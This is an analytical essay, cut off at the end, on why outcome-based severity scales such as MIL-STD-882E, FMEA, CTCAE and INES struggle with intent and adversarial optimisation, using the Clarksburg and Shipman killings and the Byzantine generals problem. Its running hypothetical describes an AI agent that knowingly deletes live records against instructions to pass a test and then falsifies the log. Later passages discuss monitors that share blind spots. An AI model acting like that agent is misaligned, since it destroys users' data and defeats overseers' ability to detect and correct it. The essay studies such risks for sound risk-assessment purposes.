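# Why outcome-based severity scales struggle with intent and adversarial optimization

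## How outcome-based severity scales work

An outcome-based severity scale ranks events by the harm they did or could credibly do, regardless of what caused them. Engineers use such scales to decide which hazards to deal with first. Cancer researchers grade side effects with them, and nuclear regulators use one to tell the public how serious an event was. More recently, groups that collect reports of AI failures have adopted them.

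Suppose two companies each lose $40,000 of work when records are deleted from a live database. At the first company, a clean-up script with a date error removes current records along with old ones. At the second, an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, has been instructed to leave the live records alone and mentions this instruction in its working notes. It deletes the records anyway because doing so lets its task pass a test, then rewrites the log to make the loss look like routine expiry. Nobody is hurt in either case, and the repairs cost the same. An outcome-based scale correctly gives both events the same grade under its own rules, though most managers would still want to hear about the second event first.

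The script's error is a random fault, used here broadly to mean a failure whose time and place do not depend on the harm it will do or on the defences in its way. (Reliability engineers often reserve "random" for hardware that wears out and call a software bug "systematic", since it recurs whenever the same conditions do.) The agent is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions because they lead to a result and changes them when circumstances change. It is also a misaligned AI, an AI system whose behaviour or goals depart from what its developers or users intend. A system can have one of these properties without the other. A route planner is goal-directed and usually does what its users want, while a chatbot that picked up a habit of insulting customers in training is misaligned although it pursues no goal.

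By rewriting the log, the agent works against its overseers, the people and automated checks meant to notice, correct or stop a system. This is a small case of adversarial optimization, which means searching for actions that achieve a goal despite the defences, and adapting to those defences.

### Severity, likelihood and the risk matrix

The US military has one of the most explicit versions of the method. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, sets out how defence programmes should find and grade hazards in the systems they buy. The thresholds and probability levels described here come from the 2012 text. A later edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is labelled Change 1.

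In the standard, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, or "mishap". Severity is the size of the mishap's potential consequences, which the assessor places in one of four categories. Meeting any one of a category's criteria is enough.

| Category | People | Monetary loss | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Irreversible significant impact |
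| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Reversible significant impact |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Reversible moderate impact |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Under $100,000 | Minimal impact |

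At $40,000 each, the two database losses belong in category 4. The monetary column counts repair, clean-up, injury costs, liabilities and known fines, so a large enough fine could move an event up a row. The table has no column for the event's cause.

The assessment combines severity with likelihood, which is how often people expect an event to happen, usually based on failure rates. MIL-STD-882E has six likelihood levels, lettered A to F, and an appendix gives suggested probabilities for them. "Frequent" (A) means a probability of at least one in ten, "Probable" (B) one in a hundred to one in ten, "Occasional" (C) one in a thousand to one in a hundred, "Remote" (D) one in a million to one in a thousand, and "Improbable" (E) below one in a million. Level F, "Eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and a programme cannot reach it through training, warnings or protective equipment.

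Each number is a count of mishaps divided by a measure of exposure, which may be flight hours, missile firings, miles driven or the life of one item. The choice of measure can change the rating. A valve that has caused three mishaps in 60,000 flight hours has a rate of 0.00005 per hour, which is Remote. Over a service life of 5,000 hours, the same valve has roughly a 22% chance of causing at least one mishap, which is Frequent. The standard requires programmes to document the numerical definitions they use, and it generally treats representative rate data, where available, as preferable to verbal judgement.

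The risk matrix then joins the two halves. Each cell combines one severity category with one probability level and gives a level of risk.

| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2. Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3. Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
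| 4. Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

If the valve's mishaps are Critical, the risk is Medium using the hourly figure and High using the lifetime figure. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. A hazard with Negligible severity never rises above Medium risk, even if it occurs every day. In the database example, this limit applies to both the script and the agent.

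Failure rates of this kind suit random faults. The valve will keep failing at about the same rate if its design and use don't change, because it can't choose when to fail. For an opponent that adapts to the defences, the past rate is not a reliable guide to the future one.

Software already fits this scheme poorly, and the standard makes a partial exception for it. For safety-significant software functions, assessors combine severity with a "software control category", which reflects the function's autonomy, authority and redundancy. The resulting criticality index determines how rigorously the programme must analyse and test the code. The Department of Defense warns against confusing this index with risk. The approach could be relevant to AI agents because it grades software by what it could do without human intervention, but it doesn't account for what the software is trying to achieve.

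### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, adds a third number. A team walks through a process step by step, lists the ways in which each step can go wrong (the failure modes), and scores every one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. The product is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number, which is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores, can run from 1 to 1,000. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen pathway*, a paper on a hospital project, gives typical definitions. It defines severity as the potential impact on the specimen, the diagnosis and the surgeon's decisions, occurrence as the frequency of the failure under routine practice conditions, and detection as whether staff could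 spot the failure before it reaches the next step or does harm. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to spot.

Bry, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, show the arithmetic at work. Their subject was a radiotherapy system whose cameras track the surface of a patient's body and switch off the beam if the patient moves too far. Three medical physicists and two radiation therapists found 38 failure modes, with risk priority numbers from 4 to 210. The highest belonged to patients who hold their breath during treatment. Staff sometimes record a new breathing baseline that is out of tolerance and override the limit, so that the patient's lungs, and the organs around them, may not be where the plan puts them. The team gave this a severity of 7, an occurrence of 5 and a detection score of 6:

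7 × 5 × 6 = 210

Nine failure modes scored 100 or more, a cut-off that the team chose partly to keep the number of cases manageable.

Quite different failures can get the same risk priority number. Selecting the wrong breathing trace for a treatment scored 7.5 × 2 × 8 = 120, and placing a test object wrongly during the daily equipment check scored 8 × 3 × 5 = 120. The first failure is rarer and harder to notice, while the second is slightly more severe. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), the car industry's joint handbook has replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". The scores also depend on who gives them. When two physicists first scored the radiotherapy list independently, their products for the nine leading items differed by as much as 66 points.

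In the fourth failure mode on the list, which looks more like misconduct, staff inappropriately override an alarm that the patient has moved out of tolerance. It scored 6.5 × 4 × 7 = 182, and the recorded cause is "not following workflow". The score would be the same whether the therapist was tired or knowingly ignored the rule. FMEA can therefore include a person overriding a safeguard, but it rates only how often the failure happens, how serious its effect is and how easy it is to detect.

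The detection score lets FMEA partly separate the two database losses. If both get invented scores of 2 for severity and 3 for occurrence, a script error that shows plainly in the log might get a 3 for detection, for a product of 18, while the agent's doctored log might get a 9, for a product of 54. The gap reflects the concealment and would be just as wide if a faulty disk had corrupted the log. A team would also have to have already thought of log tampering as a failure mode to give the higher score, which assumes that the tampering won't change when someone installs a better check.

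### Side effects and nuclear events

Medicine grades harm to a patient without first settling where the harm came from. The National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) lists unwanted signs, symptoms and diseases that appear around the time of a treatment, and grades each on a common pattern:

1. Mild: few or no symptoms, and no need for treatment.
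2. Moderate: the patient needs minimal, local or non-invasive treatment, or has trouble with tasks such as shopping and managing money.
3. Severe but not immediately life-threatening: the patient needs hospital care, is disabled by the effect, or has trouble with self-care such as washing and dressing.
4. Life-threatening: the patient needs urgent intervention.
5. Death related to the event.

For anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood, for example, grade 1 covers values from the lower limit of normal down to 10 grams per decilitre, and grade 2 covers values from there down to 8. Anything lower is grade 3, as is a need for transfusion. A patient at 7.5 therefore has grade 3 anaemia whether the drug, the cancer or an unrelated bleed is responsible. By definition, an adverse event "may or may not be considered related" to the treatment. Doctors also assess the cause, since a trial has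 to establish what the drug does to people, but they do this separately and it doesn't change the grade.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), by contrast, was designed to tell the public promptly, and in consistent terms, how much an event matters for safety. Its designers were experts first convened in 1989 by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual* describes seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Events without safety significance are "deviations" and are rated below the scale, at level 0. The scale covers the transport, storage and use of radioactive material as well as power plants, so a lost source from a hospital and a damaged reactor can both receive a level. Safety significance includes more than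 injury, so an event can receive one of the lower levels because safeguards failed, even if nobody received a dose of radiation.

### Harm done and harm that could have followed

The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades a hazard by what it "could result in", usually before anything has happened, while the medical criteria, CTCAE, grade the patient's condition as the doctor finds it. INES covers both actual and potential harm, since it counts releases of radiation and weakened safeguards. The AI harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur.

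Suppose both companies in the database example had made a backup an hour before the deletion, which is why the loss stopped at $40,000. The event stays Negligible on a scale of actual harm. A scale of the worst credible harm is based on what would have happened without the backup, so if the loss would have been $2 million, the event becomes Critical. This second approach counts near misses, which the first mostly leaves out, but it requires raters to judge what is credible.

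The script's error can damage only the tables named in its code and whatever depends on them, which limits the worst credible outcome. For the agent, that outcome depends on which permissions it held, how capable it was and what it was trying to achieve. An assessor could reasonably argue that a system that falsifies a log to finish a small task might do something worse in a larger one, and could raise the grade for that reason. Intent would then affect the grade through the forecast of harm. But the category table gives no rule for how far to raise the grade, so two assessors who predict different future harms would reach different categories from the same facts.

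### An AI scale that records intent separately

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have applied the outcome-based approach to AI. Their AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model reads the reports and scores the harm. An early version of the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* scored harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories that follow CSET's framework, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The current version keeps the five levels and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation, for a total of thirteen categories. An incident with no reported harm of a given type is scored as negligible for that type.

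The tracker also labels intent, but its software keeps that label out of the severity score. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two separate requests to the language model for each incident. The first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and labels the kind of risk and its cause, including whether the cause was intentional. The second rates severity using only structured information about the reported harms. Mylius withheld the commentary in the original reports because it had contributed to misclassifications. This was a sensible way to make the scores more consistent, but it also means that the model rates severity without information about intent, which is what distinguishes the agent from the script.

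After incidents are scored, the charts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* let readers filter by both intent and severity, for instance to see how many cases of severe physical harm had an intentional cause. The risk classification also includes a subdomain called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but an incident in that subdomain with $40,000 of damage gets the same financial score as a bug that causes the same amount of damage.

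Severity scores can be imprecise even when they leave out intent. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in the ten original harm categories, producing 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which is conventionally called "fair". Ten incidents are a small sample, and the reviewers worked from incomplete reports. Still, raters ordinarily disagree when they use outcome scales, so a scale that included intent should be compared with this level of agreement rather than with perfect agreement.

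The intent label is also ambiguous. It records whether a risk appears as an expected or an unexpected outcome "from pursuing a goal", but doesn't specify whose goal. On a page of the AI Incident Database that covers 988 classified incidents, 416 are labeled "intentional", 560 "unintentional" and 12 "other". A separate label gives the main cause as a human in 281 cases, AI in 699 and something else in 8. At least 127 incidents must therefore be labeled both intentional and mainly caused by AI, since only 289 have a human or other cause. The AI systems in those incidents did not necessarily have intentions of their own, because the database's example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone has programmed to deceive. Under that definition, a developer's deliberate deception and an agent's falsified log receive the same label.

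## How safety and medical scales set deliberate harm aside

The MIT tracker has a label for intent, though an ambiguous one. Most of the older scales have none because they exclude deliberate harm before grading starts. The exclusion is usually in a definition or scope note, so someone who reads only the severity table will miss it.

### Accident in the definitions

The Department of Defense's military standard defines a mishap as an event "resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as something that could lead to an "unplanned event", and its severity categories and probability levels apply only to mishaps. Every programme that uses the standard must use these definitions. Read strictly, they give the sabotage of a fuel line no severity category or probability level, even if it would destroy the aircraft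 just as a worn seal would.

A standard for buying weapons needs some limit of this kind, because a missile that kills the people it was aimed at has worked as intended. The safety engineer's job is to keep it from killing anyone else. The department makes an exception only for environmental damage. Its definition of "mishap" includes such damage from planned events, such as a scheduled test firing that pollutes a river, but excludes planned harm to people or equipment.

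The word "unintentional" also leaves open whose intention matters. In the database example, nobody at the company meant to lose the records, so an assessor could reasonably call the agent's deletion a mishap. But the agent chose to delete them, knowing it had been told not to. An exclusion written with saboteurs in mind may therefore not cover deliberate acts by a misaligned AI, and the company would then treat them as accidents.

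In cancer medicine, the National Cancer Institute counts a symptom or disease as an adverse event only if it is "unfavorable and unintended". The word "unintended" mainly separates a treatment's side effects from the effects doctors want. Taken literally, it would also exclude anaemia in a patient whom somebody was secretly poisoning. But a doctor who didn't know about the poisoning would record that anaemia and grade it like any other, because the exclusion can be applied only once somebody knows the harm was intended.

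The nuclear scale, INES, excludes deliberate harm most plainly. In its public leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, the International Atomic Energy Agency restricts INES to the safety aspects of civil events and states that it is "not intended for use in rating security-related events or malicious acts" that deliberately expose people to radiation.

The IAEA does rate theft, though. It puts a lost or stolen source of low activity at level 1 and a lost or stolen highly radioactive sealed source at level 3, with each level meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The level is the same whether the source was lost through carelessness or stolen, presumably because an uncontrolled source is equally dangerous to the public either way. If a thief hides the source in a colleague's office to make him ill, the scale covers the theft but is not meant to rate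 the deliberate exposure, which was the purpose of the crime.

### Foreseeable attacks on industrial safety systems

Industrial engineers handle deliberate harm more explicitly. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers the electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe, such as the controls that shut a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The 2010 edition requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised action in their hazard analysis, alongside faults and foreseeable misuse. If such an action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, they should carry out a separate security threat analysis, then a vulnerability analysis to work out what protection the system needs. For the security work, the standard refers them to other documents, including the IEC 62443 series on industrial control systems.

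Safety analysts are thus meant to look for possible attacks, but other specialists assess them. The reliability targets in IEC 61508 suggest why. For a shut-off system that a plant rarely needs, "safety integrity level 3" means that the average probability of the system failing when needed is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Engineers can work towards that target by using data on component failures, duplicating parts and testing regularly. They can't use these methods to estimate how likely someone is to log in and disable the system.

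The separation causes relatively few problems here, provided the second analysis happens, because engineers have to ask about attacks before anything has gone wrong. Hospitals mostly have to ask after a patient has come to harm, when an attack may look like an illness or a mistake.

### The Veterans Affairs rule

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs more than 1,200 health facilities and has a written procedure for separating accidents from deliberate acts. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms* and the centre's guide for investigators together give the following sequence:

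1. Staff report an adverse event, or a "close call" that could have harmed a patient but did not.
2. A reviewer scores the event's severity and its probability, usually in that order, using a matrix called the Safety Assessment Code. The score determines what type of review follows.
3. For events that need one, a team from several disciplines begins a root cause analysis, which looks for the basic reasons why the event happened and for changes that would prevent another.
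4. The team first answers a screening question about whether anyone thinks the event resulted from a crime, a purposefully unsafe act, alcohol or drug abuse by staff, or the abuse of a patient. The VA National Center for Patient Safety puts such events outside the scope of the patient safety programme.
5. The facility deals with an intentional unsafe act through an administrative investigation or another administrative channel. A suspected crime can also go to criminal investigators.

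These documents predate March 2023, when a new directive replaced the 2011 patient safety handbook, according to the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's watchdog. The department still uses root cause analysis. Facility directors must ensure that each analysis is finished within 45 days of facility leaders learning that it is needed (VA Office of Inspector General, 2026).

The severity score comes before the question about intent, so a fatal medication error and a murder by the same drug can receive the same score at the second step. Deliberate acts are separated from mistakes later, based on what people think happened, so an intentional act that everyone takes for a mistake stays in the process for mistakes.

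In that process, investigators must find a preceding cause for every human error and departure from procedure, so they can't stop at "the nurse made an error". If a technician misses steps because nobody told him about the checklist, the remedy is to make the checklist easy to find. If clinicians break a rule because everyone on the ward does, managers have to address the incentives behind the habit. These are good questions about an accident. If someone had deliberately poisoned a patient, the same questions would probably lead investigators to an unlocked drug cupboard, which is a real weakness but doesn't adequately explain the death.

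The boundary can be hard to draw even when the facts are known. Defense Media Network gives the example of a surgeon who wilfully ignores a mandatory "time out", or safety pause, as a deliberately unsafe act. If the surgeon skipped the pause because the whole department does, that would look more like the kind of local habit that root cause analysis is supposed to investigate. The rule also does not exclude all intentional harm, since VA counts suicides and suicide attempts by patients as adverse events. It mainly excludes wrongdoing by staff and the abuse of patients.

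*VA's Approach to Patient Safety*, from the VA National Center for Patient Safety, describes older hospital investigations as part of a "name and blame" culture, concerned with correcting or disciplining individuals. VA wanted staff to report mistakes and close calls, which happen far more often than actual injuries and can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt. People are less willing to report if the report could end their careers, so VA reserved blame and punishment for intentionally unsafe acts and kept those acts out of the reporting process, which depended on trust. Navy Medicine similarly does not use information from its safety reports for disciplinary action, and any other review an event needs takes place separately.

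The drawback is that the people who look most closely at unexpected harm are looking for accidents. This can go wrong, as it did at the VA hospital in Clarksburg, West Virginia. In 2017 and 2018, Reta Mays, a nursing assistant there, gave patients insulin that drove their blood sugar fatally low. She pleaded guilty in 2020 to seven counts of second-degree murder and one of assault with intent to commit murder.

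According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Care and Oversight Deficiencies Related to Multiple Homicides* (2021), four patients on the ward had severe episodes of low blood sugar within about three weeks in spring 2018. One needed 16 ampoules of concentrated glucose in 29 hours, which used up the hospital's supply. Staff filed no patient safety reports. Two nurses reviewed the schedules and patient assignments to check whether a colleague had mistakenly given insulin to the wrong patient. Three of the ward's doctors and the medical director in charge of inpatient care did not consider malice, and doctors generally attributed the episodes to malnutrition or acute illness. In seven of the eight cases in the plea deal, doctors did not pursue tests that might have shown where the insulin came from.

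The Inspector General blamed poor hiring checks, open access to drugs, weak communication and missing reviews, but not the rule on intentional acts, so the case is weak evidence that the rule does harm. A rule for redirecting intentional acts can't help until somebody suspects one, and for months hardly anyone suspected murder. Nobody sent a suspected murder to the wrong office, and when the hospital's director finally asked for a criminal investigation, on 27 June 2018, it began the next day.

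### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in northern England, left much less to notice than the strange laboratory results at Clarksburg. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, many of them older women. In January 1986 he visited one of them, an 81-year-old with a bad chest, at home and almost certainly injected her with a lethal dose of diamorphine, which is medical heroin. Sixteen years passed before the inquiry concluded that he had killed her.

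Shipman certified his victims' deaths as natural. The Shipman Inquiry also examined concerns about his failure to report deaths to the coroner, the official who investigates suspicious or unexplained deaths. An adverse-event system starts from a report that something went wrong, and Shipman was the person best placed to write that report. The records showed elderly patients dying of common illnesses of old age, so there was no recorded adverse event to grade. The agent in the database example hides harm in the same way, on a smaller scale, when it makes the lost records look like routine expiry.

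Each death looked ordinary, but the total was unusually high. In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice for the government, compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his surgery with the number expected from other local doctors. Baker estimated that by 1998 there had been 175 excess deaths among women aged 65 or over and 49 among men of that age. Spiegelhalter and Best report that the total of 224 was almost exactly the number of victims in that age group that the inquiry later confirmed.

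The inquiry then wanted to know whether routine monitoring could have raised the alarm. Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, tested a method from industrial quality control on the annual death figures of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, from 1993 to 1999. For each doctor and year, the team converted the number of deaths into a score that allowed for the patients' ages and for ordinary variation between doctors. A doctor with normal mortality should average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A "cumulative sum" chart adds up the evidence from year to year. In a common form of the chart, the running total is:

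new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this year's score − *k*)

Here *k* is half the size of the increase that the chart is designed to detect. A good year lowers the total, though never below 0, and a run of bad years raises it towards an alarm threshold. In *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, Thomas puts Shipman's average score at 1.7 in the early 1990s, when he had about ten more deaths a year than expected, and at 6.6 by 1998, when he had nearly forty. If a chart is designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations, *k* is 1. With an illustrative threshold of 3, a doctor who scores 1.7 every year adds 0.7 a year to the total and sets off the alarm in the fifth year, while a single year at 6.6 adds 5.6 and sets it off immediately.

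Aylin and colleagues set thresholds to detect an increase of two standard deviations, and 33 of the 1,009 doctors, including Shipman, set off the alarm. They calculated a 97% chance of detecting an increase of that size and a 5% false-alarm rate. These figures describe the chart's statistical performance. They can't be used to estimate how often it would catch murderers in general, because the data included only one known murderer. When the team tested for a much larger increase, Shipman and 11 other doctors set off the alarm. An investigation of those 11 found that many of their patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high figures.

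The study could not show how early Shipman might have been caught, because its data began in 1993, long after he had started killing. A separate analysis by Spiegelhalter and others, also published in 2003, suggested that a similar chart could have picked him out at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest and shortly before the death of the woman with the bad chest, his 65th victim. At least two-thirds of the known killings came later. But Spiegelhalter and Best stress that this was possible only in theory, since nobody had the necessary data on individual doctors at the time. England and Wales also had more than 27,000 family doctors. If the study's alarm rates held for all of them, the more sensitive setting would have flagged nearly 900 and the stricter one about 320.

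Outcome data can therefore help to find a deliberate killer, at least one who kills this often. The alarm means that too many patients are dying, and somebody then has to find out why. Fewer deaths give analysts less evidence. In August 2019, more than a year after suspicion of murder at Clarksburg had reached the top of VA's health service, its analysts looked back at the hospital's mortality for April to June 2018. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, they saw a "blip" but no "worrisome signal", and the hospital's rate of low blood sugar readings was below the VA average. The Inspector General criticised the review as minimal, but the analysts knew what they were looking for and still didn't find it in their standard figures.

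### A death is a death

A defender of outcome-based scales could accept all of this and say the grades are still right. A fatal insulin overdose does the same harm to the patient whether the nurse misread a label or meant to kill. That harm is grade 5 on the cancer scale and Catastrophic on the military one. Raising the grade for murder would confuse the size of the loss with the guilt of whoever caused it, and guilt is a matter for criminal law.

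This is a good defence of the grade, but it also counts against the exclusion clauses. A stolen radioactive source already gets an INES level. The definition of "death" likewise covers both murders and accidents, and a hospital would need to count both to know how many patients it has lost.

Besides using severity grades for counting, people use them to decide what to do next and, together with the likelihood, to judge how much an event should worry them in future. Both of these uses depend on what caused the event. If a patient dies because a nurse picked up the wrong one of two similar vials, the hospital can store the vials apart or change a label. The next nurse will be trying to give the right drug, so the change should make another death less likely. Past errors with similar vials also give the hospital a rough idea of how often to expect such errors.

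If the nurse chose the vial to kill, the new label does not help. The hospital has to keep the nurse away from patients, preserve evidence and look for earlier victims. It also has to limit who knows about the inquiry, whereas root cause analysis brings in the people closest to the work, who might include the killer. At Clarksburg, managers took Mays off patient care on 5 July 2018. Physicians from the Inspector General's office reviewed the records of more than 200 patients for the criminal investigation, and the Inspector General recommended a wider clinical review of patients Mays might have harmed in other ways. The chance of another death depended on Mays's intent and her access to patients and insulin, and very little on the hospital's usual rate of insulin errors.

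Some precautions work against both mistakes and deliberate harm. After the murders, the hospital put a camera in the medication room and set up a group to track emergency drugs such as concentrated glucose. These measures, like locked drug carts, would help expose both careless and dangerous staff. Other precautions prevent only mistakes. A rule that only nurses may inject patients would stop most accidental injections by nursing assistants, but an assistant could evade it deliberately. Mays told investigators that she had once added insulin to a syringe of saline and handed it to a nurse, who unknowingly injected the patient with it.

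The two companies that lost $40,000 of records are in a similar position. The first can correct the date in its script, run a test and reasonably expect the problem not to return. The second lost the same amount, but it can't tell from its logs how often this has happened before, because the agent was able to rewrite them.

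## What an optimizing opponent does to the grades

The second company still has to decide how worried to be about its agent, and the usual method is to estimate a severity and a likelihood. Those estimates rest on four assumptions: harm falls at random among the possible failures, safeguards fail independently of one another, each kind of failure occurs at a steady rate, and the recorded incidents and tests are a fair sample of what the system might do. Ordinary accidents can break these assumptions too, often because several failures share a cause. An opponent can break them more thoroughly because it adapts to the defences. Here, an opponent is anyone or anything that carries out adversarial optimization. It doesn't have to be seeking harm, since the agent in the database example was only trying to pass a test.

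### Harm drawn at random

Imagine a system that can fail in ten ways. Nine of the failures would cost $10,000 each and the tenth would cost $10 million. If one failure happens and all ten are equally likely, the average loss is:

(9 × $10,000 + $10,000,000) ÷ 10 = $1,009,000

An opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible picks the tenth failure every time, causing a loss of $10 million, about ten times the average. On the US military's severity scale, the average loss would be Critical, while the $10 million loss would be Catastrophic.

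Few opponents can choose so freely. Suppose an opponent can discover only three of the ten failures, drawn at random, and uses the worst of them. The costly failure will be among the three 30% of the time, so the average loss is about $3 million. If the opponent can discover five, the average loss rises to about $5 million. The expected harm therefore depends on how much of the system the opponent can explore, which past failure rates don't measure.

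The severity also depends on the opponent's goal. A saboteur looks for the $10 million failure, while an agent trying to pass a test looks for whatever will pass it. If that is one of the $10,000 failures, the agent will cause a $10,000 loss every time, far below the average for random failures. An assessor who assumes the worst outcome for every goal-directed system will sometimes grade too high.

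Many outcome-based scales do better here because they don't use averages. Under MIL-STD-882E, an assessor would put the tenth failure in the Catastrophic category from the start. An opponent who chose that failure would change only its likelihood. If the assessor had rated it Improbable, the opponent would raise its risk on the matrix from Medium to High.

Combinations of minor failures are harder to catch this way. Suppose the database company's nightly backup fails about one night in 2,000, which costs $500 of staff time to fix. About as often, somebody deletes live records by mistake, which costs $40,000 if there is a backup. Each failure alone is Negligible. If both happen on the same day, the company loses $2 million, which is Critical. By chance this would happen about one day in 4 million, so an assessor who thought of the pair could reasonably call it Improbable. But an opponent who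 can cause both failures could cause them on the same day.

A team doing a failure mode and effects analysis normally scores its failure modes one at a time. The 38 that the radiotherapy team found can form 703 pairs and 8,436 groups of three, far more than five people could discuss. Engineers can analyze combinations with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must coincide to produce an accident. To keep the work manageable, they usually set aside combinations that are too improbable to matter. This is reasonable for random faults, but it can discard the combination that an opponent would arrange.

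Combinations matter in accidents too. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, cite the accidental 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. They argue that the important question about an attack on a substation is whether it could cause a blackout on that scale. Analysts can answer that only by studying the whole grid, whether an attack or a storm brings down the substation.

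### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a company has two checks on its software, each of which misses 10% of faults. Out of 1,000 random faults, the first check misses 100. If the second check is independent of the first, it catches 90 of those and misses 10. Together they miss 1%:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

The multiplication is valid only if the faults that get past the first check are no harder than average for the second to catch. Common causes often make them harder. Two alarms may share a power supply, or two inspectors may have learned from the same faulty manual. Reliability engineers commonly add an allowance for shared failures.

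The allowance depends on how many faults fall into a blind spot that both checks share. The table keeps each check's overall miss rate at 10% and treats the checks as independent outside the blind spot.

| Share of all faults in the shared blind spot | Random faults that both checks miss | Attempts aimed at the blind spot that both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | No shared blind spot |
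| 0.1% | 1.1% | 100% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% |

In the second row, a company that tested its checks with random faults would measure a joint miss rate of 1.1% and might see nothing wrong. Only one fault in 1,000 lands in the blind spot, so it hardly affects the company's accident record. But neither check offers any protection against an opponent that finds it. An allowance calculated from past accidents can therefore be accurate for future accidents but useless for an attack.

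Even without a shared blind spot, the protection implied by the 1% figure depends on what the overseers do after a check catches an attempt. If they shut the system down at the first catch, its chance of ever succeeding is 1%. If they only block each attempt and keep the system running, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A random fault can also occur many times, but not in response to having been blocked.

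According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, companies that run AI agents typically supplement traditional security monitoring with another AI. This AI reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. Two such monitors might miss the same problems if they are copies of the same model or depend on the same evidence. In the database example, a second monitor would add little if both read only the log that the agent had rewritten.

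### Byzantine faults

A faulty component can also send conflicting information to different parts of a system. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out how many working components a system needs to tolerate this. They described the problem using generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may do anything. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

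Three generals can't manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that he was told to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. For the same reason, the second lieutenant has to obey the order he received. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

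Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, then follows the majority, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three messages and reach the same decision.

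In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* traitors, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same limit applies even if the generals only need to agree approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of each other.

If faulty components can give wrong answers but each gives the same answer to every recipient, a majority vote among 2*m* + 1 components can handle *m* faults. Three components can therefore handle one fault, and five can handle two. If faulty components can give different answers to different recipients, the system needs four components to handle one fault and seven to handle two, so an engineer who planned only for the first kind of fault would have built in too few.

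If the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of traitors. A lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs conflicting orders by comparing them. For the database company, this suggests that the number of monitors may matter less than whether the agent can alter what they read.

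The "traitors" in the paper are a metaphor for malfunctioning computer components. A broken sensor that sends different readings to two computers counts as a traitor, although it has no goal. This is a strength of the approach because it lets engineers design for the worst possible behaviour without establishing anyone's intent.

They still have to choose *m*. Planning for one traitor among four components seems safe if the components fail independently. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty at any moment, the chance that two or more are faulty together is about 6 in a million. But if all four run the same software, an opponent who finds a flaw in one can use it against all of them, and the guarantee no longer applies. A shared bug can also make them fail together by accident.

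### Likelihood as a fixed rate

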